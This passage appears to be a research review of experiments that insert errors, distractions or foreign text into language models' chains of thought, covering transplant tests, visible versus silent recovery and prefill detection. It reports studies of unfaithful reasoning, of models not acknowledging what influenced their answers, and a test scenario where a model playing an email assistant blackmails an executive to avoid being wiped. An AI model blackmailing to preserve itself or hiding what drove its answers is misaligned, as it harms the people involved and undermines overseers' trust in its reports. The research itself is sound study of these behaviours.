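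Aggarwal and colleagues' instruction to use "the logic provided" is another problem, because a reader that follows it should give the wrong answer even if it could have rejected the logic under a neutral prompt. The size of this effect is unclear. Gong and colleagues found that telling readers to prioritise their own evidence did not reduce the damage, but they didn't test an instruction to follow the message. Repeating the experiment with the same corrupted chains and the request "answer the question" would test the effect directly.

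### Does the harm depend mostly on the writer?

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a chain depends mainly on the reader, while the harm from a corrupted chain depends mainly on the writer. Their tables strongly support the first claim. On GSM8K, average Correctability differed by 50 points between readers and only 6 between writers. They base the second claim on the figures below, which give the percentage of correct answers that each writer's corrupted chains overturned.

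| Writer | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 77 | 72 | 54 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40 | 40 | 24 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 28 | 28 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 15 | 14 | 11 | 17 |
| Range across writers (points) | 62 | 58 | 43 | 38 |
| Range across readers (points) | 36 | 25 | 20 | 18 |

The writers differ more than the readers on every task, even though there are fewer writers. But R1's low scores largely reflect its refusal to do the editing. Without R1, the range across writers falls to between 30 and 45 points, still wider than the range across readers. Without Phi-4-Reasoning as well, the remaining two writers differ by only 4 to 12 points. Once R1 is excluded, the claim that writers matter more therefore depends heavily on Phi-4-Reasoning.

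The researchers also compared how readers ranked the writers, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Readers agreed fairly well on which writers did the most harm, with an average τ of 0.60. Agreement about the two extreme writers could be enough to produce this result. If every reader ranked Phi-4-Reasoning first and R1 last, any two readers would have a τ of at least 0.67, even if they ordered Gemma and Llama differently.

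Phi-4-Reasoning may have written more convincing errors, but it may also have made larger changes or produced more confusing text. Two people and a language model judged whether 1,000 corrupted chains, 250 from each writer, were coherent. They agreed on 925 and classed 227 of those (24.5%) as incoherent, meaning unreadable, unrelated to the question or gibberish. The paper doesn't break this number down by writer, so nearly all of the 250 from Phi-4-Reasoning could in principle have been incoherent. It also doesn't report results without the incoherent chains.

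A coherent chain might also contain no effective error. The judges checked only that it was a recognisable attempt at the question, so a correct chain from R1 would have passed. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes another common failure, in which a model solves the problem correctly and then forces a wrong ending. In one example, it got the correct answer, 18, and then changed the calculation to get 36. That model had been given a target answer and Aggarwal and colleagues' writers hadn't, so the problem may be less common in their data. Where it does occur, the model reading the supposedly corrupted chain can find the correct answer in it.

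The writer's effect therefore combines how readily it corrupts a chain, how well it does so, and the influence of its ordinary prose. If a program inserted the same error into all four writers' chains, the first two factors would be removed.

### Differences between readers

When disagreements between models arose naturally, the model reading the opposing answer mattered more than the model that gave it. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models label short texts, for example as sarcastic or literal, and explain their choices. Each model then read another model's opposing label and explanation and decided again. The researchers scored how far this moved the reader, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete reversal. Average scores varied more between readers (standard deviation 0.19) than between the models whose labels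 they read (0.10).

These were judgements about language with only two possible answers, and the explanations came with a stated label, so the result doesn't directly contradict the one on corrupted mathematics. Much of the influence may have come from the labels. When the researchers removed all the explanations in one test, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell only from 0.53 to 0.45. Qwen 2.5 72B's score rose from 0.13 to 0.53, perhaps because the researchers had also removed the explanation for its own first answer.

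Hao and colleagues gave the same flawed text to different models. They chose a wrong answer for each question and presented it in four ways. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

| What accompanied the wrong answer | GPT-4o (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (%) | Qwen3-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
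| General text that did not solve the question | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Wrong reasoning about the question | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

The researchers picked these questions because GPT-4o seemed likely to abandon a correct answer on them, so the comparison is skewed against it, and it looks by far the easiest to mislead. The 17-point difference between the other two models in the last row is a fairer comparison, and it suggests that models respond differently to identical text.

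All three readers adopted the wrong answer more often when given wrong reasoning about the question than when given general text. The reasoning was about 100 tokens longer than the general text, so length could have contributed. But the general text was about 130 tokens longer than the bare claim, and it made DeepSeek less likely to adopt the answer. Length alone can't explain both results, so the content of the reasoning probably mattered.

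A model's size does not reliably predict whether it will resist an error in a chain it is given. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, Phi-4 14B lost a smaller share of its correct answers on all four tasks than any other model, including Llama 3.1 70B, which is five times larger. Laustsen and colleagues found that neither size nor a model's consistency when answering alone reliably predicted how easily it changed its answer. Models differ more when they can go on reasoning after a distraction. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, inserted reasoning about an unrelated problem into the chains of 15 models. On mathematics questions that all of them could normally solve, Qwen3 1.7B still answered correctly 98.4% of the time, while the much stronger AM-Thinking-32B did so only 33.4% of the time.

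Aggarwal and colleagues did not test models trained to reason at length, which might resist corrupted chains better. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) reports that models kept correct answers to factual questions more often if they reasoned before responding to another model's argument. But reasoning first may not help if the other model's text has already determined the answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), Batra, Thukral and colleagues studied cases where Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer after reading responses from other copies of itself. In 65.4% of these cases, it already gave its new answer when forced to respond before writing any reasoning, compared with 22.3% of cases where it changed its answer without seeing other responses.

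### Mistakes the writers made by themselves

Deliberate corruption may produce errors unlike those that models normally make. Pal and colleagues avoided this by moving ordinary chains between five reasoning models. Their main test used 100 problems from MedCalc-Bench, in which a model calculates a clinical value from a patient's notes. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to delete only the sentences that stated the answer. Some final calculations may have remained, so this reduced copying but may not have ruled it out.

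Two models gave the same answer about 25% of the time without a shared chain, and up to 66% of the time with one. Average accuracy with a shared chain was never above 41%, so on average two models can't have agreed on the correct answer more often than that. At least 25 of the 66 percentage points must therefore be agreement on the same wrong answer. This would rarely happen by chance, since the answers are mostly numbers rather than a choice between a few options.

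The next table gives each model's accuracy on these problems after o4-mini removed the stated answers. Each row shows where the chain came from.

| Source of the chain | Nemotron 1.5B (%) | OpenThinker 7B (%) | GPT-OSS 20B (%) | QwQ 32B (%) | DAPO 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chain | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 |
| Nemotron 1.5B | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| OpenThinker 7B | 21 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 25 |
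| GPT-OSS 20B | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 |
| QwQ 32B | 34 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 37 |
| DAPO 32B | 31 | 40 | 39 | 40 | 41 |

Chains from the two weakest models lowered the accuracy of all three stronger ones. GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 45% without a chain to 24% with Nemotron's and 26% with OpenThinker's. With only 100 problems, chance could explain a drop of a few points, but it is much less likely to explain a drop of about 20.

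GPT-OSS did no better with its own chain than with none, so it didn't need one for these problems. But after reading a worse model's reasoning, it got many problems wrong that it had otherwise answered correctly. A model with a high question-only baseline may therefore still follow a flawed chain in a transplant test.

The answers stated in the chains explain only part of the drop in accuracy. Nemotron's chains reduced QwQ's accuracy to 22% with the answers left in and to 30% with the answers removed. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 21% and 24%.

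More agreement also doesn't mean better reasoning. Pal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small DeepSeek model on these medical problems. Agreement between other models that read its chains rose from 11% before training to 39% after, but their average accuracy barely changed, from 30% to 29%.

A chain that ends in a wrong answer can even help the model that reads it. Gong and colleagues studied 87 questions that the model Kimi K2.6 had answered wrongly. Kimi's messages lowered the reader's score by 22.8 points on the 18 questions the reader could solve alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on the other 69. In most cases where the messages helped, the correct answer appeared in Kimi's reasoning. *Wrong but Useful* (2026) also separates the correctness of a message's answer from its effect on the reader. Deceptiveness can't measure such benefits because it counts only questions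 the reader already gets right.

### The missing test of the writer

These experiments show that models often follow another model's flawed reasoning, some much more than others. They don't show whether a model relies on the reasoning it writes, because Aggarwal and colleagues never gave a corrupted chain back to the model that wrote it. Phi-4-Reasoning's corrupted chains overturned 77% of the other models' correct answers on GSM8K, but the same chains might have changed its own answers just as often or hardly at all.

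The closest available comparison is Phi-4 14B, which Microsoft developed into Phi-4-Reasoning. It was the hardest reader to mislead on all four tasks, but on the newly written questions it was still fully susceptible to Phi-4-Reasoning's corrupted chains. Being closely related to the writer evidently didn't protect it, but the two models have different weights and training, so Phi-4 can't stand in for the writer.

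Pal and colleagues gave models their own chains, with the stated answers removed, but didn't add errors. Suppose a model writes a flawed chain for the pens problem and answers 15. When it gets the chain back, it should answer 15 again whether it relied on the chain or reached 15 some other way and wrote the chain to fit, so the repeated answer can't distinguish the two explanations. An inserted error that leads to 20 could, because a model that follows the chain should switch to 20.

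Aggarwal and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could give each of the four writers its own corrupted chains. They would also need a question-only baseline for each writer and repeated runs with the unedited chains. The paper reports the baseline only for the readers and the repeated runs for neither group.

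## Recovery from inserted errors

A model that can keep reasoning after an edit may find the error and fix it. Suppose the pens chain begins "3 × 12 = 38" and the model continues "Wait, 3 × 12 is 36. 36 − 8 = 28, and half of 28 is 14." The model read the faulty step and built its answer on the corrected one, but it looks insensitive to its chain because the answer is the same as before the edit.

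Recovery means reaching the right answer despite an inserted error or distraction. In visible recovery, the text corrects the error. In silent recovery, the answer is right but the text never explains why. For example, the model might write "38 − 8 = 30. Half of 30 is 15" and then give the correct answer, 14. We would expect silent recovery from a model that bypasses its chain of thought, although a model could also repair the error internally.

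### Visible and silent recovery

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the distinction between faithful and unfaithful recovery in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. They collected correct chains from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on four sets of arithmetic word problems, 300 for each model on each set. They changed a number in each chain, deleted everything after it and had the same model finish the chain.

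Three annotators then sorted the recoveries. They counted a recovery as faithful if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation or wrote the right value straight after the wrong one. They counted it as unfaithful if the model carried on as though the right number had been there, or wrote something incoherent before recovering. "Faithful" here means only that the text supports the answer, not that it accurately reports how the model reached it.

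The table gives results for GSM8K, with the number raised by either 1 or 101.

| Model | Size of error | Recovered (%) | Visibly (%) | Silently (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 79.0 | 50.7 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 97.8 | 81.1 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 67.7 | 2.7 | 65.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 89.7 | 1.8 | 87.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 31.7 | 2.6 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 101 | 79.3 | 7.0 | 72.3 |

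GPT-4 and Claude recovered from small errors at fairly similar rates, but GPT-4 usually showed the correction and Claude almost never did, a difference that can't be seen from the answers alone.

Yee and colleagues conclude that visible and silent recovery have separate mechanisms, because changes to the experiment affected them differently. Larger errors made silent recovery rarer in GPT-4 and more common in the other two models. But a model could also detect errors the same way each time and vary only in whether it mentions them. When Claude was prompted to notice and fix any mistakes, its visible recoveries on GSM8K rose from 3% to 16% and its silent ones fell from 66% to 61%. Claude may have been reporting some repairs that it would otherwise have made silently.

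Replacing ten letters at random in the text before the error raised Claude's recovery rate on GSM8K from 70% to 99%, and nearly all of the recovery was silent. A messy edit can therefore make a model look much less dependent on its chain. Repeating the error lowered recovery. GPT-4 recovered 95% of the time when the wrong number contradicted one given earlier, 79% when it was the result of a new calculation, and 26% when the wrong result appeared twice. This is another reason to carry an error forward through the later steps.

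### Short edits to reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length recover from most short edits. von Recum and colleagues tested nine of them on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine could solve. Each model continued its own chain after one of seven edits:

- a correct next step from another model
- a paraphrase of the chain so far
- random characters scattered through the last step
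- a Wikipedia paragraph
- a wrong step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the opening sentence of a chain on an unrelated topic

With five positions and eight continuations of each edited chain, this came to about 2.9 million continuations. By the main measure, a model recovers on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations are right. Most models recovered almost every time, whatever the edit. The smallest, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, recovered least often. In a separate test on the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy was 99.8% after one wrong step and 99.1% after five, while the smallest model's fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

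Much of this recovery was visible in the text. A language model checked the 20 sentences after each edit for doubt about the preceding reasoning. Such doubt appears in 15.3% of sentences in ordinary chains. It rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. For example, after a Wikipedia passage about slavery, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and went back to it. Paraphrasing, which reduced accuracy most consistently, lowered the rate of doubt to 7.6%.

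It is less clear how much the doubt helps. Chains that reached the right answer contained only slightly more doubt than the others. When the researchers added "Wait" after each edit on the logic problems, recovery from an unrelated opening rose by 20.5 points if the edit came a tenth of the way through the chain. Recovery from a wrong step rose by less than 1 point at every position, perhaps because it was already close to its maximum.

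Expressing doubt seems to help more when a model is failing. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) took incorrect chains from the base versions of Qwen3 8B and 14B, cut them at several points and let the models continue. With nothing added, the models almost never recovered from a cut at 90% of the chain. Adding a phrase such as "Hmm, I'm not sure" improved recovery, even though the phrase did not identify the error. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found something similar in four models without special training in reasoning. These models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when told where the error was, but inserted expressions of uncertainty steered them away from wrong paths. Adding or removing a "wait" during an edit can therefore change the recovery rate by itself.

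Recovery can also take a lot of extra text. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened chains by 218% to 239% on average, depending on its position and not counting the inserted text. Much of that increase came from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, whose chains grew by 665%, and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, whose chains grew by 625%. The median increase across models was 158%, compared with only 16% after a wrong step. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote about five times as much even after a correct step from another model, so most of its extra length wasn't a response to errors.

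### When another model continues the edited chain

In another test, von Recum and colleagues came close to a full transplant experiment. They edited chains of thought 30% of the way through, then had either the model that wrote the chain or a different model continue. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model recovered.

| Model that continues the chain | Chain written by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Chain written by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Chain written by QwQ-32B |
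|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1 | 98.4 | 99.3 |

Recovery depends almost entirely on which model continues the chain, not on which one wrote it. When QwQ writes the chain and the 1.5-billion-parameter model reads it, the reader fails 32 points more often than QwQ does. QwQ still recovers far more often when the two models swap roles, so the 32-point gap doesn't by itself show that QwQ bypassed its chain. The comparison doesn't include unedited chains, so some of the small model's failures may have nothing to do with the edits.

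### Longer distractions

Li and Goyal found much weaker recovery. They let a model start on one problem, then inserted "Wait. Let me think" and the first fifth of the same model's chain of thought for a different problem. The model had to abandon the second problem and return to the first. Their main comparison used 200 problems that all 15 models had solved in all eight attempts, so we would expect scores near 100% without the distraction.

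Average recovery was 74.9% in mathematics and 59.1% in coding. General ability did not predict recovery in mathematics. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average of the 15 models on standard mathematics tests, 82.6%, but its recovery was 33.4%, while Qwen3 1.7B averaged 59.9% on the tests and had 98.4% recovery. When the distraction came from other models instead of the model's own chains, recovery changed by less than 5 points for 14 of the 15 models.

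Distractions at the very start did the most harm. Models usually begin by restating the problem, so Li and Goyal repeated the test but kept the first paragraph of the original chain. The table gives recovery in mathematics for five of the models.

| Model | At the start (%) | At the start, first paragraph kept (%) | 20% of the way through (%) | 80% of the way through (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 97.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 98.0 |
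| QwQ-32B | 53.0 | 64.5 | 79.5 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32.5 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 82.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.0 | 74.5 | 70.5 | 88.5 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 16.5 | 55.0 | 29.0 | 44.0 |

Keeping the first paragraph helped every model at the start of the chain, by between 3 points (Qwen3 1.7B) and 53.5 points (R1-Distill-Qwen-32B), probably because it restates the problem and the model can return to it. But results in the repeat run also changed at later points, where the chain should already include its first paragraph. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B improved by 28 points at 20% of the chain, and Qwen3-30B-A3B fell by 29.5 points at 80%. The two runs probably differed in some other way too, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

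In a second test, Li and Goyal examined whether models can use good reasoning. They chose problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts and started its reasoning with 20% to 80% of a stronger model's chain. The models gained little from this help. On the mathematics problems shared by all the models tested, none solved more than 9.2%. Scores on problems chosen separately for each model were higher, averaging 26.7%, but 18.6% of the supplied passages already contained the answer. The models still solved about 98% or more of the problems they could already do, so the supplied reasoning didn't confuse them. In a transplant test, a weak model reading the chain may therefore ignore an edit because it couldn't use the original step either.

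### Why the results differ

QwQ-32B recovered almost every time in one study and 79.7% of the time in the other. Several differences between the experiments probably contribute to this gap.

One difference between the studies is the length of the edits. Most of the edits by von Recum and colleagues changed a single step, while Li and Goyal inserted a fifth of a whole chain. Length seems to matter less beyond a fifth. Doubling the distraction to two fifths lowered average recovery by about 4 points across the 15 models, at the same positions and on the same problems.

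Recovery also depends on where the edit is made. The earliest single-step edits came about 10% of the way into the chain, when the model had usually restated the problem. Excluding distractions at the very start raises QwQ's average in the second study to 86.4%.

The inserted text also differs in kind. A sentence about bias in machine learning is obviously out of place in a mathematics chain, but a long attempt at another mathematics problem, written in the model's own style and introduced by "Wait. Let me think", looks much more like a normal change of approach.

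The scoring widens the difference further. A model with a 90% chance of being right on each continuation will get at least five out of eight right 99.5% of the time. It would therefore score 99.5% on the majority measure but 90% on a simple percentage of correct answers, which the second study uses. QwQ's two results may be closer than they look.

### Do models detect errors internally?

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, studied silent recovery in four reasoning models. GPT-5 wrote a short opening for each chain of thought, ending the opening with an arithmetic mistake. The model being tested continued the reasoning from there and then wrote its reply. The researchers checked the reasoning's conclusion and the reply separately.

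In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted opening contained the error 3 + 4 = 6, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B continued from it and reached $20. In its reply, the model wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and answered $18, without mentioning the change.

On GSM8K, the three distilled R1 models ended their reasoning with a wrong result but replied correctly on 55% to 77% of problems. They corrected the inserted error within the reasoning less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B corrected it within the reasoning on 42.7% of problems and only in the reply on another 20.1%. Phan and colleagues use the term "hidden self-correction" for recovery that happens only in the reply. In the egg problem, though, the reply shows the corrected sum, which Yee and colleagues would count as visible recovery. An experimenter who saves only the reasoning block will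 overestimate how often models recover without showing the correction.

The models might have ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again from the question. To test this, the researchers hid the question while the model wrote its reply. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B still recovered on 66.8% of problems, compared with 74.0% when it could see the question. The chain repeated the 3 and the 4, so the model could redo the sum from those. This result shows that the model can repair an error using the chain alone, but not that it does so when it can also see the question. Memorised answers are a less likely explanation, because models also recovered in the reply on 49% to 72% of newly written problems.

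Continuing to reason from the inserted error could lower accuracy. Qwen3-4B answered 80.5% of the GSM8K problems correctly when the researchers ended its reasoning right after the error, and about 63% when they let it continue.

Models rarely fix their own mistakes this way. In ordinary runs that ended with wrong reasoning, the reply was right only about 5% to 11% of the time. Experimenters insert errors into reasoning on problems the model can mostly solve, whereas its own errors tend to occur on problems it finds hard. Recovery from inserted errors is therefore a poor guide to how often a model corrects itself in normal use.

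To look for an internal signal, Phan and colleagues compared each model's internal states while it wrote two kinds of reply: correct replies after faulty reasoning, and correct replies after sound reasoning. They subtracted the average of the second from the average of the first to get what they call a critique vector, v. They then added a multiple of it to the model's internal state h at one layer:

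h′ = h + αv

Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K problems with inserted errors rose from 77% to almost 90% with α = 1 and fell to just over 50% with α = −1. The direction evidently affects recovery, but it may not represent error detection specifically. The states came from replies in which the model had often already written the corrected sum, so they could reflect the repair itself. The direction also favours words such as "Wait" and "Nope", which suggests a general push towards doubt.

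*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a similar signal could be used to correct models' own errors. It trained a simple classifier on internal states to distinguish correct chains from incorrect ones. The classifier scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the models expressed nearly the same confidence in both. Four methods of using this signal to correct the errors failed, including steering the internal states. The classifier already scored 0.79 after the first step, when many chains probably contained no error yet, so it may partly have measured how hard the question was. A model may also carry information about an error without using it to choose its answer.

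### Training that changes recovery

Recovery depends partly on training. Li and Goyal trained small models on correct chains from three teachers and found that students of AM-Thinking-32B recovered poorly, as their teacher does. Since the training chains were all correct, the students must have picked this up from the way the teacher reasons. Further reinforcement learning raised their recovery by 15 to 29 points, while their scores on a standard mathematics test rose by only 5 to 8 points.

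Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, directly trained a model to recover from errors. They took problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts and found a failed attempt at each. They cut each failed chain at a point from which the model succeeded about half the time, and used reinforcement learning to reward right answers from there. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, while ordinary training on the same problems raised it only to 40.7%.

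The trained model was also less affected by the text it was given. Starting from the first 30% of a wrong chain lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the original model. Starting from the first 30% of a correct chain raised it by 12.1 points, compared with 20.0. These results cover one small model and 131 problems, but they illustrate a difficulty for transplant tests. A writer model trained this way could have low sensitivity because it has learned to reconsider early steps, even if it normally uses its chain.

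### How to score recovery

In the pens problem, a model that follows the edit "3 × 12 = 38" should answer 15. Researchers can use the answer to tell whether the model recovered from the error, and read the text to see how it did so.

| What the model writes next | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait, 3 × 12 is 36", then correct steps | 14 | Visible recovery with a comment |
| "3 × 12 = 36", then correct steps | 14 | Visible recovery without a comment |
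| Steps leading to 15, then a corrected sum in the reply | 14 | Visible recovery in the reply only |
| Steps leading to 15, with no correction anywhere | 14 | Silent recovery |
| Steps leading to 15 | 15 | Followed the error |
| Steps containing some other mistake | 12 | Unrelated error |

Experimenters should save both the reasoning and the reply, and have people check a sample of the recovery labels. In 2024, Yee and colleagues could not get a language model to sort recoveries accurately. Newer models may do better, but that needs checking.

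Extra length shows how much work the recovery took:

extra length = (tokens written after the edit ÷ tokens written after the same cut with no edit) − 1

A value of 0.5 means that the model wrote 50% more than in its unedited runs. Without this baseline, a model like Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, which writes more after almost any interruption, would appear to have particular trouble with errors. The median is also better to report than the mean, because a few very long chains can dominate the mean.

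These categories can change how we interpret a sensitivity gap. Suppose the writer follows the error in 30% of runs, recovers visibly in 60% and recovers silently in 10%, while the reader follows it in 80%, recovers visibly in 10% and recovers silently in 10%. If neither model's answers vary without an edit, the writer's sensitivity is 30% and the reader's is 80%, a gap of −50 points. The whole gap comes from visible recovery, so it shows that the writer corrects the error in writing more often and gives no reason to think that the writer bypassed its chain. Force-answer mode would prevent written corrections, but it would also stop both models from working out any missing steps.

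## How models treat reasoning they did not write

Suppose a model receives the pens chain with the error "3 × 12 = 38" carried through to an answer of 15, but still answers 14. It may have checked the multiplication, or it may have given the chain little weight because the text is unlike anything it would write. Only a reaction to the content is evidence about how the model uses reasoning, so an experimenter needs to know how much of the reaction is due to the text being foreign.

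The edited step is off-policy even for the writer, which produced the original chain but would almost never write "3 × 12 = 38". For the reader, the whole chain may be off-policy. If models discount unfamiliar text, the reader may discount more of the chain than the writer does, and this difference alone could create a sensitivity gap.

### Sentences inserted into a blackmail plan

Macar and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy insertions. In their main scenario, a model plays Alex, an email assistant at an invented company. Alex learns from the emails that an executive, Kyle, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. In some chains, Alex ends up blackmailing him. In a second scenario, the model may expose private information to others, which the researchers call whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as by expressing doubt, raising an ethical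 concern or suggesting an alternative.

Some of these sentences were handwritten, some came from other models' chains, and some came from the same model's chains in other contexts. All of these are off-policy. For the on-policy version, the researchers resampled a sentence in place:

1. They cut the chain at the chosen position.
2. They had the model continue from there many times, which gave a batch of candidate sentences.
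3. They converted the candidates into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and kept those close to the intended meaning, such as doubt.
4. They put a sentence that passed this filter into the chain, let the model continue, and measured how often it still chose blackmail.

The off-policy insertions had effects close to zero on the final decision, whatever their source. The resampled ones had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. The pattern was similar when the researchers chose positions at random instead of the most influential ones.

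They also examined the 128 characters on either side of each insertion to see what happened immediately after it. The table includes a repeat of the experiment on mathematics problems. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect (%) | Blackmail: plan changed (%) | Whistleblowing: no effect (%) | Whistleblowing: plan changed (%) | Mathematics: no effect (%) | Mathematics: plan changed (%) |
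|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled in place | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, models ignored 26.1% of the sentences from other models but only 11.4% of the resampled ones. The rates of changed plans were closer, at 64.2% and 67.4%. So foreign sentences often changed what the model wrote next, even though they rarely changed its decision. One reason is that a changed plan isn't always better. After the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model dropped the subject of Kyle's passcode and considered telling others about his affair.

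On mathematics, the pattern for ignored sentences reversed, with models ignoring resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. The average local effect was still slightly larger for resampled sentences (3.84 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 3.49 to 3.59 for the others). Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Most transplant tests use mathematics, so the blackmail result is a weak reason to assume that the edits in those tests understate how much models depend on their chains of thought.

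The resampled sentences may also have worked better because they fitted the context, not because the model had written them. In one chain, the model speculated that someone else might have Kyle's passcode, and the resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative." This refers to a particular idea, whereas "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. Sentences the same model had written in other contexts barely affected its decisions despite having its style, which supports this explanation. The researchers also had an agent construct sentences using the model's token probabilities. These too had less effect than resampled ones, so making an edit probable word by word is evidently not enough to match them.

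### Handwritten text that changes the answer

Handwritten text can have very large effects if it tells the model what to do. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each of the 50 questions, the models included one item, such as Einstein, more than 99% of the time. The researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying it should avoid that item. Some sentences gave a mild reason, such as pseudo-scientific groups misusing Einstein's name, and others gave an extreme one, hatred of humans.

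| Model | No insertion: item included (%) | Mild reason (%) | Extreme reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 43.6 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 13.9 | 7.8 |

Inserting this sentence removed the expected item most of the time, even though none of these models would normally write that it hates humans while listing scientists. Models therefore don't simply ignore text they would be unlikely to write. The insertions gave a direct instruction on a question with no single correct answer, so the model had little reason to reject them. An arithmetic error such as "3 × 12 = 38" is just as specific, but the model can check it.

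In a small case study, the position of the text also mattered. The model treated the instruction as the user's request when it appeared in the user's message, and as its own decision when it appeared in the reasoning. This is another reason to put a transplanted chain where the model's own reasoning would go.

Models do not reliably report the influence afterwards. When asked why the item was missing, they acknowledged the inserted reason in 1.0% to 17.9% of cases when the reason was extreme and 14.2% to 70.9% when it was mild.

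### Detecting inserted text and resisting it

A model can detect that someone else wrote part of its output, and it can also not follow that text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured these separately, as detection and resistance, in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They used everyday choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept only questions on which a model gave the same preference in all seven rewordings, which left 652 questions for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

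In the condition closest to a transplant test, the researchers started the model's reasoning with text that leaned towards the option it didn't prefer, cut it off in mid-sentence and let the model continue. They counted resistance if the final answer departed from the position in the inserted text. To measure detection, they then asked whether anyone had inserted any of the model's earlier output, and scored the answers with

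balanced accuracy = (share of inserted text flagged + share of genuine text accepted) ÷ 2

Opus 4.5 distinguished inserted reasoning from genuine text with 67.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It never flagged genuine text, so it must have flagged about 35% of the inserted reasoning. It returned towards its usual answer in 48.6% of cases.

In about 25% of cases, Opus resisted the inserted reasoning without flagging it, so resistance doesn't necessarily mean that a model recognised the reasoning as foreign. In 11% of cases, Opus flagged the reasoning but followed it anyway.

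To find out what drives each response, the researchers had other models rewrite the inserted text in their own styles while keeping its argument. They also compared text that argued for the model's preferred option with text that argued against it. They report results as odds ratios. The odds of detection are the chance that the model flags the text divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 2 means these odds doubled.

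| Change to the inserted text | Effect on detection (odds ratio) | Effect on resistance (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's style | 4.7 to 22.7 in three Claude models, 1.0 in Gemini 3 Flash | Small and inconsistent |
| Arguing against the model's preference | 1.7 to 3.7 in the same four models | 6.5 to 32.4 in all eight models |

The text's style mainly affected whether the Claude models flagged it, while conflict with a model's preference mainly affected whether the model followed it. This is fairly good news for transplant tests, because changing the style alone had little effect on the final choice. However, the result comes from questions of taste. In a mathematics problem, the nearest equivalent to a stable preference is an answer the model can reach without a chain, so we expect models to resist a transplanted chain more on questions with a high question-only baseline.

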